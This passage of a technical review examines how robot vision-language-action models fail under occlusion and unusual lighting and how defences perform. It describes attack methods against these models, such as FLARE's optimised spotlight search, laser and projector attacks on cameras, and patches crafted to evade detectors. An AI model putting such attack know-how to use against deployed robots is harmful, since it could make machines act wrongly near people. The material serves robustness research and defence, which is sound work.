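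*SaPaVe* (2026) made a similar comparison for a VLA, using the same architecture with different cameras on a real robot. The average success rate was 36.17 percent with a fixed camera, 52.33 percent with a fixed camera and wrist cameras, and 74.83 percent with a movable head camera. Adding wrist cameras to the movable camera did not help (73.16 percent).

*Look Before You Act* (2026) describes a simpler method, in which the robot chooses a viewpoint once, before a VLA starts to handle the object. This method cannot deal with an obstruction that appears later. In *ActiveVLA*, Liu, Gu and colleagues (2026) place virtual cameras in a three-dimensional reconstruction of the scene instead of moving a real camera. This can give the policy a more useful angle, but the reconstruction has no reliable data on surfaces that no real camera has recorded.

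### When the robot sees the target again and still fails

Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering the View*, tested whether a better view leads to a successful task. In their simulator, a robot with two working arms has a single camera on a third arm, and an occluder appears in front of the target during the run. They compare the view from the moving camera with the view it would have had if it had stayed still:

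$$\text{CVG} = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=0}^{H-1}\big[V(C_h,x_h)-V(C_0,x_h)\big]$$

$V$ is the visible fraction of the target, which equals one minus the occlusion severity. $C_0$ is the camera's position when the occluder appears, $C_h$ is its position $h$ steps later, and $x_h$ is the arrangement of the robot and objects at step $h$. Both terms use the same arrangement, so the measure does not count cases where the target becomes visible only because the robot has moved it.

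When occluders appeared at unexpected times, π0.5 gained an average of 34.42 percentage points of visibility by moving the camera, almost as much as the best policy in the study, A-FAR, at 34.77 points. Yet π0.5 completed 4.0 percent of the tasks, compared with 20.3 percent for A-FAR. When the occluders appeared at the same stages as in training, π0.5 completed 42.0 percent. The unexpected occluders also appeared more often, so timing alone may not explain the drop in π0.5's completion rate.

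A moving camera changes the apparent position of everything in the image, so a robot can have an object in full view and still reach for the wrong place. A-FAR avoids this by converting what the camera records into positions relative to the robot's base. When Luo and colleagues used positions relative to the camera instead, A-FAR gained nearly as much visibility, but its success rate without occluders fell from 52 to 29 percent.

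All four policies that Luo and colleagues tested in simulation succeeded less often with a clear view than when occluders appeared as in training, by 14 to 29 percentage points. π0.5 succeeded in 13.0 percent of the clear runs and 42.0 percent of the occluded ones, and A-FAR in 50.0 and 69.7 percent. More of the target was visible in the clear runs, but every demonstration had included occluders, so a clear view was unfamiliar. LIBERO-Occ makes the opposite change, adding occluders to scenes that policies were trained on without them, and unfamiliarity may also explain part of the large losses measured on it.

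## Unusual lighting

Unusual lighting, unlike occlusion, usually leaves the whole object in view. In published tests, some models perform almost as well under changed lighting as under normal lighting, while others fail nearly every time.

### What light changes in an image

A simple formula describes how a patch of surface appears in a camera image, and simulators use something similar:

$$I_c = \min\Big\{1,\ g\big[R_c\,(A_c + V L_c\cos\theta) + H_c\big]\Big\}$$

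The subscript $c$ stands for the red, green or blue channel of the image. $R_c$ is the share of that colour the surface reflects, $A_c$ is the ambient light arriving from all sides, and $L_c$ is the light from a lamp. The angle $\theta$ measures how far the surface faces away from the lamp. $V$ is 1 where the lamp's light reaches the surface and 0 in shadow. $H_c$ is the highlight, a mirror-like reflection of the lamp, and $g$ is the camera's exposure. Any value above 1 is clipped to 1, the brightest value the image can store.

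The camera records $I_c$, but the object's own colour is $R_c$. Suppose a red ball reflects 80 percent of red light and 10 percent of green and blue, while a blue ball reflects 80 percent of blue light and 10 percent of red and green. Under pure green light, both balls appear the same faint green, and no vision system could tell them apart by colour. Under pure red light, the red ball is bright and the blue one nearly black, so they differ in brightness but not in hue. Real lamps are rarely this pure, and other light in the room usually preserves some of the colour difference.

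| Change | Effect on the image | Cue most at risk | Cue that usually survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | All values rise or fall by the same factor | Lettering and faint texture, when the scene is very dark | Hue and strong edges |
| Colour cast | The balance between the channels shifts | Hue, such as which of two mugs is red | Shape and position |
| Shadow | One region darkens and gains an edge of its own | Outline, because the false edge can look like the side of an object | Hue, if the ambient light is white |
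| Highlight | A bright spot appears and moves with the lamp or camera | Colour and print beneath the spot | Outline |
| Clipping | All values above the limit become equal | Colour and edges in bright areas, such as a white rim on a white plate | Darker objects |

Clipping destroys information by capping each channel at 1. If a mug has red, green and blue values of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, tripling the light gives 1, 0.6 and 0.6, a pale pink. At five times the original light, all three values reach 1 and the mug looks the same as a white mug beside it.

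A colour cast therefore mainly threatens object identification, while a false edge mainly threatens localisation. A shadow that hides a handle could affect where the robot grasps. These claims are inferred from the formula, though, and no published experiment appears to have measured which cue each kind of light damages in a VLA.

### High scores in one benchmark, collapse in another

LIBERO-Plus varies the colour and direction of the lamp's light, the strength of highlights, and whether the arm and objects cast shadows. Fei and colleagues call the ten models they tested relatively resilient to such changes. Success rates fell by an average of 30 percentage points, about half as much as when the camera moved, but the losses ranged from 6 to 72 points. The table shows success rates in percent for some of the models.

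| Model | Ordinary light | Changed light |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, one model for all suites | 97.6 | 91.6 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, one model per suite | 97.1 | 85.8 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 79.6 |
| OpenVLA-OFT without wrist camera | 95.3 | 68.2 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 59.1 |
| Nora | 87.9 | 31.0 |
| WorldVLA | 79.1 | 29.4 |
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 4.4 |

In *RoboSeed*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested ABot-M0, a VLA that combines image and language features with those of a separate network for scene geometry. They trained it only on the ordinary LIBERO demonstrations. It solved 1,084 of the 1,142 lighting variants (94.92 percent) in the final version of LIBERO-Plus, with one attempt at each. The joint version of OpenVLA-OFT had already reached 92.7 percent on the same variants.

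In *Lights, Camera, Malfunction*, Watanabe, Sato and Yoshioka (2026) found almost the opposite result with a spotlight. They added a lamp to the simulated LIBERO scenes and ran SmolVLA 500 times per suite and condition. In one condition, they randomised the lamp's settings for every run, and in another they used a fixed setting that a search had found to be especially harmful. They also tested an optimised spotlight on OpenVLA. All figures are success rates in percent.

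| Suite | SmolVLA, ordinary light | SmolVLA, random spotlights | SmolVLA, optimised spotlight | OpenVLA, ordinary light | OpenVLA, optimised spotlight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 81.2 | 15.4 | 0.0 | 84.0 | 1.6 |
| Object | 89.4 | 7.8 | 0.0 | 64.8 | 11.2 |
| Long | 58.4 | 22.4 | 0.0 | 54.8 | 10.4 |

### How FLARE searches for a spotlight

The search method, FLARE, controls six properties of the lamp: hue, saturation, the brightness of its colour, intensity, height and beam width. The lamp's position over the table is fixed, and it always points at the centre of the workspace. FLARE is a black-box attack, so it needs only the robot's movements.

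For each run $i$, it scores a lamp setting $\theta$ by

$$L_i(\theta) = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{t=1}^{S}\lVert \mathbf{P}_t-\mathbf{P}'_t\rVert + \lambda_1\lVert \mathbf{P}_T-\mathbf{P}'_T\rVert + \lambda_2\,\mathbb{I}_f$$

$\mathbf{P}_t$ and $\mathbf{P}'_t$ are the positions of the hand at step $t$ without and with the spotlight, and $S$ is the maximum number of steps. The first term is the average distance between the two paths, and the second is the distance between their end points. $\mathbb{I}_f$ is 1 if the task fails and 0 otherwise. The team set $\lambda_1$ to 2 and $\lambda_2$ to 5. If the distances are in metres, a failure usually adds more to the score than both distances together, so the search will favour lamps that cause failure and, among these, the ones that move the arm furthest from its usual path.

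FLARE tries 300 settings, the first 50 at random. It then compares the settings that have scored well with those that have scored badly, and proposes new ones that resemble the good ones. To save time, it runs only five of the suite's ten tasks in each trial, alternating between two sets of five. A search took 4 to 14 hours on one graphics card.

Optimising the attack mattered much less for spotlights than for adversarial patches, where random noise often did little harm and the optimised pattern caused most of the failures. On the Object suite, SmolVLA lost 81.6 of its 89.4 points under random spotlights alone. Its average-case robustness is therefore poor, as is its worst-case robustness, at least for this distribution of lamps. The random draws cover the full range of colours, so many of these lamps are unlike any found in a kitchen.

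### Do wrist cameras explain the difference?

Fei and colleagues attribute the good scores in LIBERO-Plus to the wrist camera. When they replaced the third-person image with black frames and left the wrist image unchanged, three models still succeeded in 43.6, 43.0 and 67.3 percent of runs, but success fell nearly to zero when both images were black. They conclude that changed light mostly affects the third-person view, while the wrist view stays fairly stable.

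In the black-frame experiment, some policies could often finish a LIBERO task with the wrist view, perhaps because the objects lay close to their usual places. But the wrist image in that test was undisturbed, while a red lamp over the table reddens both views. The experiment did not measure how well a policy performs with a reddened wrist image.

Retraining OpenVLA-OFT without its wrist camera is a better test. Under changed light, the two-camera version lost 11.3 points and the one-camera version lost 27.1, so the wrist camera seems to help. But the one-camera version succeeded in 68.2 percent of runs, compared with 4.4 percent for OpenVLA, which also receives only the third-person image. The camera therefore accounts for about 18 of the 81 points that separate OpenVLA from OpenVLA-OFT. Action chunks, which OpenVLA lacks, may explain some of the rest by limiting the build-up of small errors.

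A wrist camera does not guarantee protection against unusual lighting. Watanabe and colleagues tested SmolVLA on a real SO-101 arm with a wrist camera and a fixed camera. The model put a red ball into a bin in 27 of 40 trials under ordinary light and in none of 40 under a spotlight.

### Brightness seems to matter less than colour

LIBERO-MOR changes the strength and direction of the light but not its colour. Its brightness test makes the light stronger or weaker by 10, 40 or 75 percent. Its shadow test dims the lamp to 90, 64 or 34 percent of its normal intensity, also dims the ambient light, and tilts the lamp by up to 30 degrees. This is mainly a test of dim light from an unusual direction, despite its name. The table gives success rates in percent for five of the seven models that Chen and colleagues tested.

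| Model | Undisturbed | Brightness: mild / medium / strong | Shadow: mild / medium / strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 97.0 | 74.0 / 75.0 / 74.5 | 74.0 / 75.5 / 74.0 |
| TBD-VLA | 95.5 | 62.5 / 68.0 / 66.5 | 65.0 / 71.5 / 66.5 |
| GR00T-N1.7 | 95.0 | 62.0 / 66.5 / 61.0 | 63.0 / 63.0 / 62.5 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 92.5 | 68.5 / 67.0 / 65.0 | 67.5 / 66.0 / 65.0 |
| UniVLA | 79.0 | 56.0 / 52.5 / 45.0 | 52.5 / 52.0 / 37.0 |

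Every model lost between 23 and 33 points under a 10 percent change in brightness, which is hard to notice. Unrelated mild disturbances in this benchmark cause similar losses, so these can't be attributed to the light. Comparing the mild and strong versions is more informative. Four of the models differed by at most four points between them, which is within sampling error. Only UniVLA clearly did worse in the strong versions, losing another 11 points for brightness and 15.5 for shadow.

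Dimming the light by two thirds does little harm to most of these policies, but FLARE's lamps can have any hue, so coloured light could explain much of the damage. However, FLARE changes colour, intensity, height and beam width together, and no one has published its results for white lamps alone.

LIBERO-Plus also includes coloured light, so colour cannot fully explain the difference between the benchmarks. Their mix of lighting changes may also matter. Fei and colleagues filtered and rebalanced their test variants. Removing easy ones should have lowered the lighting scores, but Nora's rose from 31.0 to 45.7 percent and WorldVLA's from 29.4 to 43.7 percent. The rebalancing probably caused the rise, which would mean that the choice of lighting changes can move a model's score by about 15 points.

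### Shadows, reflections and training

LIBERO normally renders neither shadows nor reflections, and Watanabe and colleagues left them off during training. They turned both on for every test, including those under ordinary light, so the presence of shadows and reflections alone cannot explain why SmolVLA's success rate fell from 89.4 percent under ordinary light to 7.8 percent under the spotlight. But a narrow spotlight may cast much harder shadows than the usual lamps, and the policy had never trained on images with shadows. Rerunning the spotlight tests with shadows and reflections off would separate their effect from that of colour and brightness.

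The models also differ in their training. Watanabe and colleagues trained the part of SmolVLA that produces actions from scratch on LIBERO, so all of its robot training data came from scenes under one kind of light. This may have made it unusually fragile. However, OpenVLA failed just as badly even though it was trained on a large and varied set of real-robot recordings, so varied training data does not guarantee robustness.

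OpenVLA is the only model with results in both tests, and its success rates were similarly low: 4.4 percent under LIBERO-Plus's lighting changes and 1.6 to 11.2 percent under the optimised spotlight. The apparent conflict therefore comes largely from comparing different models. If OpenVLA-OFT kept 85 percent success under FLARE's random spotlights, the choice of model would matter more than the type of lighting. If it fell to 10 percent, the lighting changes in LIBERO-Plus would be too mild to support the claim of resilience.

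### Training with random hues

A common remedy is to randomly alter the colours of the training images while keeping the demonstrated movements. Watanabe and colleagues trained a second SmolVLA this way. They rotated the hue by up to 180 degrees in either direction, so that a red object could take on any colour, and also varied saturation, brightness, contrast and sharpness.

Retraining seemed to work in simulation. On the Object suite, the retrained model succeeded in 89.8 percent of runs under ordinary light, 91.6 percent with random spotlights and 93.2 percent with an optimised one. On the other two suites, the spotlights lowered its success rate by at most three percentage points. It is unclear whether the search for an optimised spotlight was repeated on the retrained model, so a spotlight designed for this model might do more harm.

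The retrained model's hand also stayed closer to its normal path. The team measured trajectory error only in runs that had succeeded under ordinary light and then failed with the spotlight. Under the optimised spotlight, the original model's average error was 22 to 36 centimetres, depending on the suite, and one run strayed 115.5 centimetres. Any failed run will differ from a successful one, but the retrained model's few failures offer a rough comparison, and their average errors were only 4 to 9 centimetres. The spotlight evidently caused large wrong movements, though not necessarily towards another object.

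The team removed all colour from the test images to find out what the retrained model had learned. The table shows success rates in percent.

| Suite | Original, colour | Original, grayscale | Random hues, colour | Random hues, grayscale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 81.2 | 0.0 | 79.4 | 80.1 |
| Object | 89.4 | 10.0 | 89.8 | 90.5 |
| Long | 58.4 | 0.0 | 50.2 | 47.8 |

The retrained model succeeded with grayscale images, which shows that these tasks can be done without colour. The original model therefore failed because it depended on familiar colours. Even on the Object suite, where the policy has to fetch a particular grocery item, shape, brightness and position were enough.

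Watanabe and colleagues conclude that the retrained model discards colour as noise. The grayscale test alone does not prove this, because a model might use colour when it is available and still succeed without it. To settle this, they needed a task in which the right and wrong objects differed only in colour.

### Red ball or blue ball?

The real arm had two balls in front of it, identical except for colour, and was told to pick up the red or the blue one. The policies had trained on 240 demonstrations that covered all arrangements of the two balls over four positions. Each model ran 80 trials per lighting condition, 40 for each instruction. The cameras' automatic exposure and white balance stayed on, so they could compensate for part of the change in light.

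The attack was a red, green or blue spotlight. The team found several candidates in simulation and kept the one that did the most harm on the real robot arm. They also reported the share of failures in which the arm grasped the wrong ball, so readers can calculate the number of runs with each outcome.

| Model and training | Light | Success | Wrong ball | Other failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA, no colour changes | Ordinary | 63 | 2 | 15 |
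| SmolVLA, no colour changes | Spotlight | 17 | 14 | 49 |
| SmolVLA, random hues | Ordinary | 39 | 37 | 4 |
| SmolVLA, random hues | Spotlight | 30 | 40 | 10 |

The clearest failure of identification in the lighting experiments came from training with random hues, which lowered success under ordinary light from 78.8 to 48.8 percent. Wrong-colour grasps made up 90.2 percent of the failures. Among the 76 runs in which the arm either succeeded or took the wrong ball, it chose correctly 39 times, about as often as expected by chance. Other failures fell from 15 to four, so the arm had become better at grasping, but it could no longer identify the object that the instruction named.

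The training method explains why. When the software turned the red ball green or blue in a training image, the instruction still called it red and the demonstrated hand still went to it. Across many such images, a ball's hue gave the network no information about its name. The network could still have told the balls apart by comparing their hues, since both shifted by the same amount, but it evidently did not learn to do so.

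The spotlight affected the original SmolVLA differently. Its success rate fell to 21.3 percent, but it grasped the wrong ball in only 14 of its 63 failures (22.2 percent). The other 49 must have had a different immediate cause, such as missing both balls or dropping the right one.

Colour recognition may still have suffered. In the 31 runs that ended in success or with the wrong ball, the arm chose the right ball 17 times, compared with 63 out of 65 under ordinary light. The Wilson interval for the rate under unusual light is 38 to 71 percent, which includes chance. Some of the 49 other runs may have headed for the right ball and failed to grasp it, so the true rate could be higher. Recording which ball the hand approached in every run would show how many failures arose before the grasp.

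### ChromaGuard keeps the hue

Watanabe and colleagues' own method, ChromaGuard, makes one change to this training. It varies saturation, brightness, contrast and sharpness as widely as before but leaves the hue alone. In its ideal form, the training would solve

$$\min_{w}\ \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\Big[\max_{\phi\in\Phi}\mathcal{L}\big(f_w(T(x;\phi)),y\big)\Big]$$

The inner part searches for the alteration $\phi$ of an image $x$ that makes the output of the model $f_w$ deviate most from the demonstrated action $y$, and the outer part adjusts the model's parameters $w$ to reduce that error. Finding the worst alteration for every image would take too long, so the software draws alterations at random. ChromaGuard therefore trains for average-case robustness over a wide range of alterations.

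With this training, SmolVLA picked the right ball and completed the task in 95.0 percent of 80 trials under ordinary light and 88.8 percent of 80 under the spotlight. It chose the wrong ball in none of its four failures under ordinary light and in two of its nine under the spotlight. On the task with a single red ball, it succeeded in 67.5 percent of spotlight trials, the same as the model trained with random hues. ChromaGuard therefore avoided the loss of colour recognition without losing robustness on that task.

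ChromaGuard works under a coloured spotlight even though it never varies hue, which the spotlight changes. To find out why, the team trained versions that each kept one more property constant, and tested them in 40 trials per condition.

| Training | Ordinary light | Spotlight |
|---|---|---|
| ChromaGuard | 95.0% | 88.8% |
| Saturation also constant | 92.5% | 87.5% |
| Contrast also constant | 90.0% | 75.0% |
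| Sharpness also constant | 97.5% | 62.5% |
| Brightness also constant | 67.5% | 60.0% |
| Brightness and saturation varied only slightly | 82.5% | 45.0% |

Watanabe and colleagues stress the low scores of the version with constant brightness. But that version was already weak under ordinary light and lost only 7.5 points under the spotlight, while the version with small variations in brightness and saturation lost 37.5. It would be odd if slight variation in brightness protected a model less than no variation. Wide variation in either property may be enough to protect a model, or separately trained models may differ a good deal by chance. One training run per version isn't enough to tell which. None of the versions grasped a wrong-coloured ball under ordinary light, which supports the idea that leaving hue unchanged preserves colour recognition.

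Red and pink are a harder test because they differ mainly in saturation and brightness, both of which ChromaGuard varies. Under ordinary light, ChromaGuard succeeded in 82.5 percent of 40 trials, compared with 65.0 percent for the original model and 50.0 percent for the one trained with random hues. Under the spotlight, it succeeded in 72.5 percent. In all 11 failures the robot grasped the wrong object, so the errors were in identifying the object rather than in reaching or grasping.

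### π0.5 chooses the ball at chance

The same methods gave much weaker results with π0.5. The table again shows the number of runs out of 80.

| Training of π0.5 | Light | Success | Wrong ball | Other failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No colour changes | Ordinary | 38 | 35 | 7 |
| No colour changes | Spotlight | 15 | 23 | 42 |
| Random hues | Ordinary | 32 | 38 | 10 |
| Random hues | Spotlight | 38 | 37 | 5 |
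| ChromaGuard | Ordinary | 41 | 39 | 0 |
| ChromaGuard | Spotlight | 44 | 33 | 3 |

With ChromaGuard, π0.5 grasped a ball in every trial under ordinary light but succeeded in only 51.3 percent because it often chose the wrong ball. The original π0.5 chose no better, grasping the right ball 38 times and the wrong one 35 times. Because π0.5 had no working colour recognition to begin with, these trials can't show whether ChromaGuard would preserve it. They do show that ChromaGuard made grasping more reliable under the spotlight, where failures other than wrong-ball grasps fell from 42 to 3.

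Watanabe and colleagues suspect that π0.5's early training left it poor at distinguishing colours, but the totals fit other explanations equally well. A policy that ignored the instruction and always took the red ball, or always took the ball in the same position, would also score 50 percent. Repeating each scene with the opposite instruction would test these explanations. If the arm took the same ball both times, the problem would lie in how the policy uses the instruction, even if it could distinguish the colours.

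### Navigation agents and light aimed at the camera

Changes in lighting can also disrupt robots that move through rooms. In *Shedding Light on VLN Robustness*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2025) varied the brightness of simulated homes in which an agent had to follow an instruction, such as finding a given kind of object. For one agent on the object-finding task, a random fixed brightness made 23 percent of previously successful runs fail. Searching for a harmful brightness in each run raised this to 60 percent, and switching the light on and off at moments chosen to turn the agent away from its goal raised it to 96 percent. The same number of switches at random moments still made 86 percent fail, so most of the increase over a fixed brightness came from the switching itself rather than its timing.

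These figures probably overstate the effect of any single lighting condition. The search could try many brightness levels and stopped as soon as the agent failed once, so a failure caused by ordinary variation between runs would count as a successful attack. A fair control would run the agent the same number of times under normal light. The agents also navigate houses and don't have to grasp objects precisely, so their failures are weak evidence about how a VLA controls an arm.

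A light shone into the lens can disturb the camera's image without changing the illumination of the scene. In *Phantom Menace* (AAAI 2026), Lu, Chen and colleagues studied lasers that saturate the camera's sensor and rapidly pulsed lasers that draw coloured stripes across the image. The stripes appear because many cameras record an image row by row, so each pulse reaches only some rows. The team simulated laser blinding by adding recorded laser patterns to the robot's normal images, and also used simulated attacks to train more robust models.

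Their attacks also include using a projector to cast a false image into the camera's lens, which corrupts its signal, or onto the scene. An image projected onto the scene is a form of lighting, but its pattern could serve the same purpose as a printed adversarial patch, except that the attacker can switch it off.

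## Training, extra cameras and other defences

Engineers can try to protect a robot by changing its training data, its vision encoder, the images sent to the policy, or the cameras. A good score after such a change can still be misleading. An attacker may design a new patch against the defended model, and a model that tolerates dim light may fail when a box hides its target. The model may also have become robust by ignoring a cue that other tasks need. For example, after training with random hues, SmolVLA could not distinguish a red ball from a blue one.

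### Training on disturbed scenes

Fei and colleagues made training data for LIBERO-Plus by replaying the movements from the original LIBERO demonstrations in altered scenes and keeping the runs that still succeeded. The resulting set has more than 20,000 demonstrations with added objects, new backgrounds, changed light, moved cameras, reworded instructions or degraded images. Replaying works because none of these changes affects where the robot's hand has to go. The data include no moved targets, because automatically generated movements for them were unreliable, and no new starting poses.

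They then trained the joint version of OpenVLA-OFT on this data for 100,000 steps. By comparison, in *StarVLA-α*, Ye, Gao and colleagues (2026) built a simple model and, for this test, trained it only on the ordinary LIBERO demonstrations. The table gives success rates on LIBERO-Plus in percent.

| Disturbance | OpenVLA-OFT | OpenVLA-OFT after training on disturbed scenes | StarVLA-α, ordinary LIBERO data |
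|---|---|---|---|
| Moved camera | 55.6 | 92.8 | 48.7 |
| Starting pose | 21.7 | 30.3 | 63.4 |
| Instruction | 81.0 | 85.8 | 86.8 |
| Light | 92.7 | 94.9 | 95.8 |
| Background | 91.0 | 93.9 | 94.6 |
| Image noise | 78.6 | 89.3 | 75.0 |
| Layout | 68.7 | 77.6 | 80.2 |
| All variants | 67.9 | 79.5 | 77.8 |

In Fei and colleagues' comparison, training on disturbed scenes raised OpenVLA-OFT's success with a moved camera by 37 points. The training and test cameras differed by only five degrees, so the test conditions were close to the training conditions. Under changed light, the gain was only 2.2 points because the model already did well. The comparison has no score for the retrained model on undisturbed scenes, so it doesn't show whether the training worsened normal performance. It also lacks a model trained for equally long on ordinary demonstrations, which would show how much of the gain came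 from extra training alone.

### A stronger base model

StarVLA-α joins Qwen3-VL, a public vision-language model with four billion parameters, to a small network that outputs actions. Although it had no earlier training on robot data, its overall score is within two points of the retrained OpenVLA-OFT's, and it did about as well under changed light. A score of 95 percent on the lighting variants therefore does not show that a model needed disturbed training scenes. The benefit of those scenes is clearer for moved cameras, where the retrained OpenVLA-OFT scored 44 points higher than StarVLA-α, and for image noise, where it scored 14 points higher.

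Ye and colleagues credit the robustness to the strong vision-language model, but they did not compare different vision-language models on LIBERO-Plus. Their closest test used RoboTwin 2.0, which has tidy scenes and scenes with random clutter, backgrounds and light. A model that started from random parameters succeeded in 65.6 percent of tidy scenes and 59.8 percent of randomised ones. A model that started from Qwen3-VL succeeded in 88.7 and 87.8 percent, so randomisation lowered its success rate by about one point instead of six. This supports their explanation only indirectly, because all these models had trained on randomised scenes.

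A second version of StarVLA-α, trained on four benchmarks together, scored 79.7 percent on LIBERO-Plus and 97.8 percent on its lighting variants. The joint training data include RoboTwin's randomised scenes, so the version in the table is the fairer comparison, although Ye and colleagues present both results as robustness without special training.

### Choosing the most harmful disturbance

Training on a fixed set of disturbances spends time on those the model already handles. *RobustVLA* describes a method that chooses disturbances during training, mostly picking the one that has done the most harm so far but giving some preference to those it has seldom tried. It then trains the model to output the same action with and without the disturbance.

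A separate part of the method deals with errors in the action itself. If $\mathcal{L}(\mathbf{A})$ is the usual flow-matching loss for a demonstrated action chunk $\mathbf{A}$, the training solves

$$\min_{\theta}\ \Big[\mathcal{L}(\mathbf{A}) + \lambda\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\epsilon}\mathcal{L}(\mathbf{A}+\delta)\Big]$$

The inner maximisation finds the small action error $\delta$ that raises the loss most. The first term preserves ordinary performance, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between that and robustness to these errors. The method trains against worst-case action errors but does not search for the most harmful pattern of pixels, as a patch designer would.

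Across 17 disturbances in LIBERO, the method raised success by 12.6 percentage points with π0 as the base model and by 10.4 points with OpenVLA. On a real FR5 arm under four kinds of disturbance, it beat π0 by 65.6 points when both had 25 demonstrations and by 30 points when they had 100. The smaller lead with 100 demonstrations suggests that more demonstrations can replace part of the defence. These averages combine results for disturbed images, actions and instructions, so they do not measure the gain in object recognition. The 17 disturbances include lighting, colour changes and irrelevant objects, but no adversarial patches and no objects placed to hide the target.

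### Training against lasers and projectors

In *Phantom Menace*, the study of lasers and projectors, Lu and colleagues trained four models first on ordinary LIBERO data and then on a mixture in which 30 percent of the data contained simulated attacks. Each attack was one of six types aimed at the camera, and its strength was random. The table shows success rates in percent for two of the models under the three attacks that use light, averaged over the four suites. All the attacks shown are of medium strength because the team reports results for the defended models only at that strength.

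| Attack | OpenVLA before | OpenVLA after | OpenVLA-OFT before | OpenVLA-OFT after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.5 | 73.7 | 97.1 | 96.4 |
| Laser blinding | 52.5 | 70.4 | 94.9 | 97.0 |
| Projected image | 42.5 | 45.2 | 95.8 | 96.2 |
| Laser colour stripes | 24.4 | 68.2 | 90.3 | 95.8 |

Lu and colleagues put the loss in normal performance at about 3 percent. Their scores work out to an average loss of only 1.4 points across the four models, but π0 lost 7.8 points on the Long suite.

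The defence helped least against projected images, the attack most similar to adversarial patches. OpenVLA gained less than three points, and its success on the Long suite fell slightly. The training may have helped so little because projected images can vary in many more ways than stripes can.

Real projectors also did much more harm than the simulated ones. Under the strongest simulated projection, the undefended π0 still succeeded in 91 percent of trials and OpenVLA-OFT in 93 percent. On a real Franka arm, a projected image cut π0's successes from ten to one in ten trials, and OpenVLA-OFT's from eight to one. The real task was different and the models had new training for it, but a gap this large is hard to reconcile with the team's claim that simulation and reality agreed closely. The team tested the defended models only in simulation, against the same six types of attack used in training,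 and did not report a new search for attack settings that would defeat them.

### Retraining the vision encoder

Xu and colleagues designed a defence against their own patch attack, EDPA, that retrains only OpenVLA's vision encoder. Let $E_0$ be the original encoder, $E$ the new one, $\mathbf{x}$ an ordinary image and $\tilde{\mathbf{x}}$ the same image with a patch. The training solves

$$\min_{E}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\alpha\lVert E(\mathbf{x})-E_0(\mathbf{x})\rVert^2 + (1-\alpha)\lVert E(\tilde{\mathbf{x}})-E_0(\mathbf{x})\rVert^2\Big]$$

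The first term keeps the features of ordinary images unchanged, and the second makes the features of a patched image match those of the same image without the patch. Xu and colleagues gave both terms equal weight. Because the new encoder imitates the old one, the rest of OpenVLA can use it without retraining. The software trains the encoder on every intermediate version of the patch and restarts the patch from random noise every 1,000 steps, so that the encoder does not learn to ignore only one pattern.

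The table shows average success rates, in percent, across the four LIBERO suites. The last two rows give results under the 2024 attacks on OpenVLA's movements, which were not used to train the encoder.

| Patch | Original encoder | Retrained encoder |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.7 | 73.3 |
| Random noise | 53.3 | 72.9 |
| EDPA | 0.0 | 34.2 |
| Action direction | 2.6 | 38.6 |
| Action error | 2.6 | 21.7 |

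With the new encoder, a patch of random noise did almost no harm. The encoder protected only partly against optimised patches, and an EDPA patch still halved OpenVLA's success rate. Protection was weakest on the Long suite, where the model succeeded in 8.8 percent of runs with the EDPA patch and 2.6 percent with the action-error patch.

Without a patch, success fell by only 1.5 points on average, but it fell by 5.3 points on the Object suite and rose by 4.1 points on Goal.

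Xu and colleagues do not say whether they optimised new patches against the retrained encoder. If they reused the old ones, the 34.2 percent success rate measures resistance to an attacker who does not know about the defence. An attacker with the retrained encoder's parameters could optimise new patches against it, so the worst-case success rate could be much lower.

Keeping the model's parameters secret would probably help to some extent, though it would protect some models much better than others. Xu and colleagues designed EDPA patches using the public base models and tested them on undefended models trained for LIBERO. OpenVLA succeeded in 25 percent of runs, compared with none when the patches were designed using the encoder of the model under attack. π0 succeeded in 76 percent, only about five percentage points below its result with random noise.

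When the patch hides an object such as the bowl, the second term still requires the encoder to output the features of an image in which the object is visible, so the encoder has to infer the missing features from the surroundings. Xu and colleagues warn that this could damage the encoder. LIBERO would rarely expose such damage, because its nearly fixed object positions make the missing features easy to infer.

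### Editing the image before the policy receives it

Another approach edits the input images without changing the policy. BYOVLA (Hancock et al., 2025) uses a large vision-language model to find image regions that are irrelevant to the task but affect the policy, and paints over them. In *RobustVLA*'s tests on π0, it raised success by 22.3 points with dead pixels and 7.3 points with random noise, but by only 4.0 points on average across all visual disturbances, so the gains on the others must have averaged close to zero. BYOVLA is also slow because it calls external models. The policy trained with RobustVLA's own method ran 50.6 times faster.

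Software that detects and removes patches would face a similar problem of deciding what is irrelevant. A brightly printed cereal box can look more suspicious than an EDPA patch that resembles a robot arm. An attacker who knows the detector can also include it in the optimisation. If $\mathcal{L}(\boldsymbol{\delta})$ measures the harm to the policy and $D(\boldsymbol{\delta})$ the detector's suspicion, the attacker would maximise

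$$\mathcal{L}(\boldsymbol{\delta}) - \mu D(\boldsymbol{\delta})$$

with $\mu$ setting how much stealth matters. A fair test of a detector has to include patches made in this way.

Successfully removing a patch does not recover what it covered. If the patch covered the handle of a mug, painting over it leaves the handle occluded, and the new pixels are a guess, like the imagined wrist views in Viewpoint Imagination. Software that restores badly lit images also cannot recover colours lost to overexposure.

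### Can a guarantee cover a whole task?

Certified defences for image classifiers prove that no patch up to a certain size can change the label of a given image. One common design makes copies of the image, each masked in a different position, so that at least one mask completely hides any patch up to that size. If the classifier gives the right label under every pair of masks, comparing the masked copies in two stages recovers that label whatever the patch looks like.

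OpenVLA chooses each part of its movement from 256 bins, so a similar proof could in principle apply to it. If the proof guaranteed the same bins for every image in a run, the robot would follow the same path with and without the patch. The guarantee for the whole run is lost if even one image fails. If each image had a 95 percent chance of passing, independently of the others, the chance that all the images in a run of 150 would pass is $0.95^{150}$, or about 0.05 percent. The real figure would be higher because consecutive images are similar, but a defence with high certified accuracy on single photographs could still protect very few complete runs.

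For models that output continuous values, a more realistic guarantee is that a patch can shift each movement only slightly. Let $d_t$ be the distance between the hand's positions with and without the patch at step $t$, and let $\varepsilon$ be the largest shift that the patch can add in one step. If the system multiplies existing differences by at most $L$ per step, then

$$d_{t+1}\le L\,d_t+\varepsilon \quad\Rightarrow\quad d_T\le \varepsilon\,\frac{L^T-1}{L-1}$$

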